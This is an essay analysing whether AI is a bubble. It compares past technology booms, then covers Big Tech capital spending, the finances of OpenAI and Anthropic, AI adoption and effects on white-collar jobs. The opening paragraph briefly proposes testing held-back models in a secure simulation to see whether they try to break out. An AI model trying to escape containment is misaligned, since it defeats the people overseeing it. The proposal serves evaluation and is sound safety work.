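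AI companies should also record evidence of whether their precautions were needed. Y2K teams tested programs by moving the clock forward on a separate system, and if an unrepaired copy crashed there, that was good evidence that the repair had prevented a failure. An AI company could likewise keep a copy of any model whose release it delayed and let outside researchers test it years later in a secure simulation. If the model repeatedly tried to break out, the delay probably prevented some harm. If nobody could make it misbehave, the delay was probably unnecessary, though it might still have been reasonable given what the company knew in 2026.

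## What past technology booms and today's economy show

Enough time has passed to judge several earlier technology booms, though not the current AI boom. British railways in the 1840s, the American space programme, the internet and telecoms companies of the late 1990s, and two earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI all disappointed some people.

### Four earlier booms

| Boom | What people expected | Money spent | What stopped or slowed it | What lasted |
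|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Dividends of around 10% a year | About 7% of national income in 1847 | Rival lines, high building costs and a financial crisis | Much of the national network |
| US space programme, 1960s | Moon bases and people on Mars | About 4% of the federal budget at its height | Taxpayers saw little direct return | Satellites |
| Internet and telecoms, late 1990s | Traffic that doubled every 100 days | Hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it borrowed | Too little traffic and too much debt | Cheap fibre-optic capacity and online business |
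| AI, 1970s and late 1980s | Human-level machines within a decade, then expert programs in every office | About $1 billion on one American military programme alone | Programs failed outside narrow problems, and funders left | Search methods, programming tools and a way to train neural networks |

Railway promoters were right about the technology. Britain's railways grew from roughly 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,000 in 1850, and trains carried people and coal far more cheaply than coaches did. But railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value over those five years, and many lines eventually paid dividends of 3% or less. Companies never built about a third of the routes Parliament had authorised.

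Carlini uses the space programme as his example of growth that stopped. NASA began in 1958 with about 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, to about 4%. Another seven years of the same growth would have taken it to 160%, so the growth had to slow, but the figures didn't show whether NASA's share would settle at 10% or at 2%. It halved within five years. Carlini attributes this to NASA having reached the moon by brute force, and to moon landings earning no money. Satellites did better because people would pay for the services they provided.

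In the late 1990s, telecoms executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. Companies that had built for the faster rate owned a lot of cable that nobody needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the Nasdaq share index fell 78% from its peak. Traffic kept growing, and firms that bought the cable cheaply later used it to carry video and cloud computing.

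The early AI booms are the clearest case of people overrating the technology itself. Carlini cites Marvin Minsky's prediction in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Programs of that time could solve toy problems, but real problems had too many possibilities to search. After a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its AI funding, and American military funding fell too. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Carlini says these "went nowhere", which is a little harsh, since one saved the computer maker DEC millions of dollars a year. But they were expensive to update and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

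One year before that collapse, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the method engineers still use to train neural networks. Someone who gave up on AI in 1987 would have judged expert systems correctly but underestimated AI as a whole, though the mistake wouldn't have mattered much for another 25 years.

### How investors lose money on something that works

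Suppose a railway costs £1 million to build and is worth £150,000 a year to its passengers. With no competitor, its owners can collect £100,000 of that as profit, a return of 10%. Then another company spends £1 million on a parallel line. The two companies cut fares to win passengers and now make £60,000 between them, so each earns 3%. The passengers' share grows from £50,000 to £90,000. The railway is as useful as its promoters promised, but passengers get most of the benefit.

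Something like this may be happening in AI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Bloomberg report that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI regain momentum. Cheaper models benefit customers at the expense of investors who had counted on the old prices.

In 2025, Carlini thought people might one day see the AI excitement of 2023–25 the way they now see the internet bubble, or might rank AI with the wheel and the printing press. The history of the railways suggests both could happen.

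### Why electricity took forty years to change factories

Even a technology that works can take decades to show up in the economic figures. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and factory productivity surged only after that.

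A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed the machines close together on several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but little else.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories, managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. But getting all of these benefits usually required a new building, so the owner of a sound old one had good reason to wait. For example, if an old factory costs $100 per unit of output to run, and a new one costs $85 to run plus $25 to pay for the building,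 the owner saves money by keeping the old factory until it wears out. Rebuilding it to the old design would then cost $125 per unit, compared with $110 for the electric factory, so the owner would switch. Old factories wore out at different times, so the change took decades even though every owner was acting sensibly.

A hospital that uses AI to draft letters and changes nothing else is like the factory with one big motor. It might gain more by reorganising appointments, records and staff around what AI can do, but it may put that off for years if its current system works. The comparison is weaker for a new company, which has no old system to protect. AI also doesn't need a new building, so the change probably won't take forty years in most offices.

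### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make a useful technology look harmful while companies reorganise to use it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how. A company adopting a new technology has to retrain people, redesign its work and write software. These are investments that pay off later, but statisticians count many of them as costs that produce nothing.

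The table shows an invented company with 100 staff, who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, some of them stop making goods to work on the reorganisation.

| Year | Staff making goods | Staff reorganising | Goods per employee | Goods plus reorganisation work, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
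| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by 44%, which gives the J shape. The company's actual productivity never fell below its starting level, and it ended up 15% higher. The statistics are also misleading after year 4, because they show 15 extra units a year without counting the 30 years of staff time the company invested to produce them. For computers, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

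The J-curve can also be used to excuse a failed investment. If the reorganisation had been a complete waste, years 2 and 3 would look the same, and only year 4 would be different. Weak productivity figures in 2026 therefore can't show whether the gains from AI are delayed or AI just isn't very useful. Comparing companies within an industry would provide better evidence. If those that reorganised around AI in 2024 are pulling ahead of similar companies that waited, the investment is probably working.

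### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The 2026 figure would be a little over 2% of American GDP, well below the 7% of British national income that went to railways. However, it covers only four companies, and not all of it is for AI.

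Carlini wrote in March 2025 that he couldn't see hundreds of billions of dollars arriving without clear benefits to society and to investors. The money has arrived, but the benefits to investors aren't clear yet. Over the past year the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% to about $62 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that free cash flow was negative in the third quarter at Amazon (by $33.5 billion), Alphabet (by $9.1 billion) and Meta (by $2.1 billion). Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company went public, although a European fine and a fall in the value of its investments had also hurt its results. S&P expects the cash flow of six large AI spenders to recover only around 2029.

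The same companies' cloud revenue is growing quickly, up from a year earlier by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Google's cloud business kept 36% of its revenue as operating profit. A very profitable business can still use up cash because it pays for servers at the start, while accountants spread the cost over the servers' useful life.

A lot therefore depends on how long the equipment stays useful. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. At that split, a company that spent $100 billion would have to recover $10.8 billion a year for the servers and networking equipment. Data centres that last 20 years on average would add $1.75 billion, bringing the total to about $12.6 billion a year before electricity,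 staff or any return for investors. If better chips make the servers obsolete after four years, the total rises to $18 billion.

This is also a reason to expect an AI crash to leave less behind than earlier crashes did. Railway lines still carried trains decades later, and fibre-optic cable could lie unused in the ground until somebody needed it. A chip that sits idle from 2027 to 2035 will be nearly worthless. The buildings, power connections and published research would keep more of their value.

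### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal attributed this partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about AI as a whole, especially since Google was winning customers with its newest model at the same time.

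Annualised revenue is a projection of recent sales over 12 months, not money a company has earned in a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, a rate of $40 billion a year, but sales grew during the quarter, so by the end of September the company could report an annualised $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that OpenAI's figure also includes a projection of how much customers will use its products.

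In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Both methods follow American accounting rules, and the choice doesn't affect profit. If the provider keeps $30 and the AI company's other costs are $50, the profit is $20 either way, but it is 20% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 29% under OpenAI's.

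The two companies' losses are much further apart than their revenues.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI's loss often appears as $10.9 billion instead. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that this adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. By the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 in the second quarter, so the losses are growing more slowly than sales. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion, which would last just under three years at that rate.

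*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reports of a $104 billion net loss over nine months. That figure is misleading because most of it was an accounting adjustment that reflected Anthropic's rising value, not money the company spent. A more serious worry is that Anthropic has promised to buy nearly a trillion dollars' worth of computing, which equals almost 15 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

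Investors don't seem very worried. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its shares have since risen 45%, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion. If investors eventually want to pay 25 times annual profit, Anthropic will need to make about $87 billion a year to justify today's price. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it will need about $350 billion of revenue a year, five times the present rate. Anthropic grew 47% in a quarter, so it could get there, but it would have to keep growing for some time while OpenAI, Google and others cut their prices.

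Some of the money also goes round in a circle. AI companies pay cloud providers partly with investors' money, and the providers count the payments as revenue. In the telecoms boom, Lucent and other manufacturers lent customers money to buy their equipment, and sales that had looked healthy vanished when the customers ran out of cash. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, some of the growth in cloud revenue could vanish too.

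### How much people use AI at work

Measures of AI adoption vary widely because they count different things. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by the middle of 2025. In August 2025, only about 10% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% in autumn 2023. Many people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it, and the Census figure counts small and large firms equally. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd.

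That last figure helps explain why AI hasn't visibly raised national productivity. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by 30%, it would save about 1.7% of all working time. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.6% a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide. If AI assisted with 30% of tasks and cut the time for each by the same 30%, it would save 9% of working time, which economists would almost certainly notice.

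王 reports that major clients' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, rose almost sevenfold in a year, while the amount of text the service processed rose about 17-fold. This suggests that customers are paying much less for the same amount of text.

### Jobs

In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies have mostly hired fewer new people rather than dismissing existing staff.

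The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If trend growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, that would account for the whole difference. An ageing population or cautious employers could have caused some of that slowdown even without AI.

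Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have stronger evidence about young workers, drawn from monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The 16% compares two groups of occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, a 6% fall in exposed occupations and a 12% rise in the others would produce the same figure.

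They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that cut all its staff equally when interest rates rose wouldn't produce this result. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of helping with it, and it remained when they left out technology firms. Interest rates could still be part of the cause if they led firms to cancel new projects that employ junior programmers.

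But young graduates have been losing their advantage in finding jobs for decades, since long before AI, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study summarised by the education policy group All4Ed (2026). *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also found nearly the opposite of the payroll study. In occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude heavily, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, but the paper detected no effect on employment.

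The two results may be compatible, because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties could easily go unnoticed. But the wage effect they found was, oddly, largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and absent among top earners. Low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and their slower wage growth after 2023 may partly reflect the end of those rises.

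### Whether people overrated AI, overpaid for it or expected its effects too soon

People who call AI a bubble may mean that its abilities were overrated, that investors paid too much, or that its effects on society were expected by now. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, Britain's railways worked, but most of their shareholders lost money.

The claim that people overrated AI's abilities looks wrong in general. Progress in mathematics and programming beat most forecasts, and so did revenue. Todd points out that even *AI 2027* had its leading company earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The claim is more plausible for messy office work, where the models' results are still below the standard Epoch AI would accept from an employee. Employers could settle this by recording what share of AI's work they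 use unchanged and how long their staff spend correcting the rest. If models in 2028 get nearly full marks on every benchmark and employers still have to redo most of the models' work, people who relied on the benchmarks will have overrated AI's ability to produce usable work, which is what matters most to a business.

It is still unclear whether investors overpaid. Some probably did, because several companies are spending as if each will win many of the same customers. But the investors who bought Anthropic shares in November are well ahead so far, and the cloud businesses are profitable. Audited cash flows up to about 2030 would largely settle the question. The rental price of three-year-old chips could give an earlier answer, because it would show whether six years is a realistic life for a server. So could the share of cloud revenue that comes from customers who pay out of their own earnings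 rather than with investors' money. Even heavy losses would not show that the investments were unreasonable in 2026.

The claim that people expected social effects too soon is true of those who thought AI would have transformed the economy by now, but most forecasters didn't expect that. Some prominent predictions are also still years from their deadlines. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Anthropic has since outlined three levels of disruption to American jobs, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that AI could eliminate a fifth of all white-collar jobs in four years. That would be more than six million jobs, about nine times the number lost since April 2023.

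Self-driving cars arrived late, and their history shows the risk of deciding too early whether a technology will succeed. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* used them as an example of a problem whose full difficulty appears only as engineers solve parts of it. Nobody seems to have expected, for example, that pranksters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Sixteen years after a promising competition in 2007, the cars had driven millions of miles but still weren't ready for general use. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. By then, its rival Waymo was already selling rides in several cities.

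Ordinary employment statistics are unlikely to settle how AI is affecting jobs. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes how such data can miss the work that new technologies create, so a count of disappearing jobs could make AI look worse than it is. Payroll records would be more useful if researchers could link them to the date each firm adopted AI. Firms that adopt it in different years face the same interest rates, so if junior hiring falls at each firm soon after adoption, AI is probably responsible. A drop in interest rates could provide another test. If companies then start hiring graduates again while AI use keeps rising, AI probably wasn't the main reason hiring had fallen. If hiring stays low, interest rates will be a much weaker explanation.
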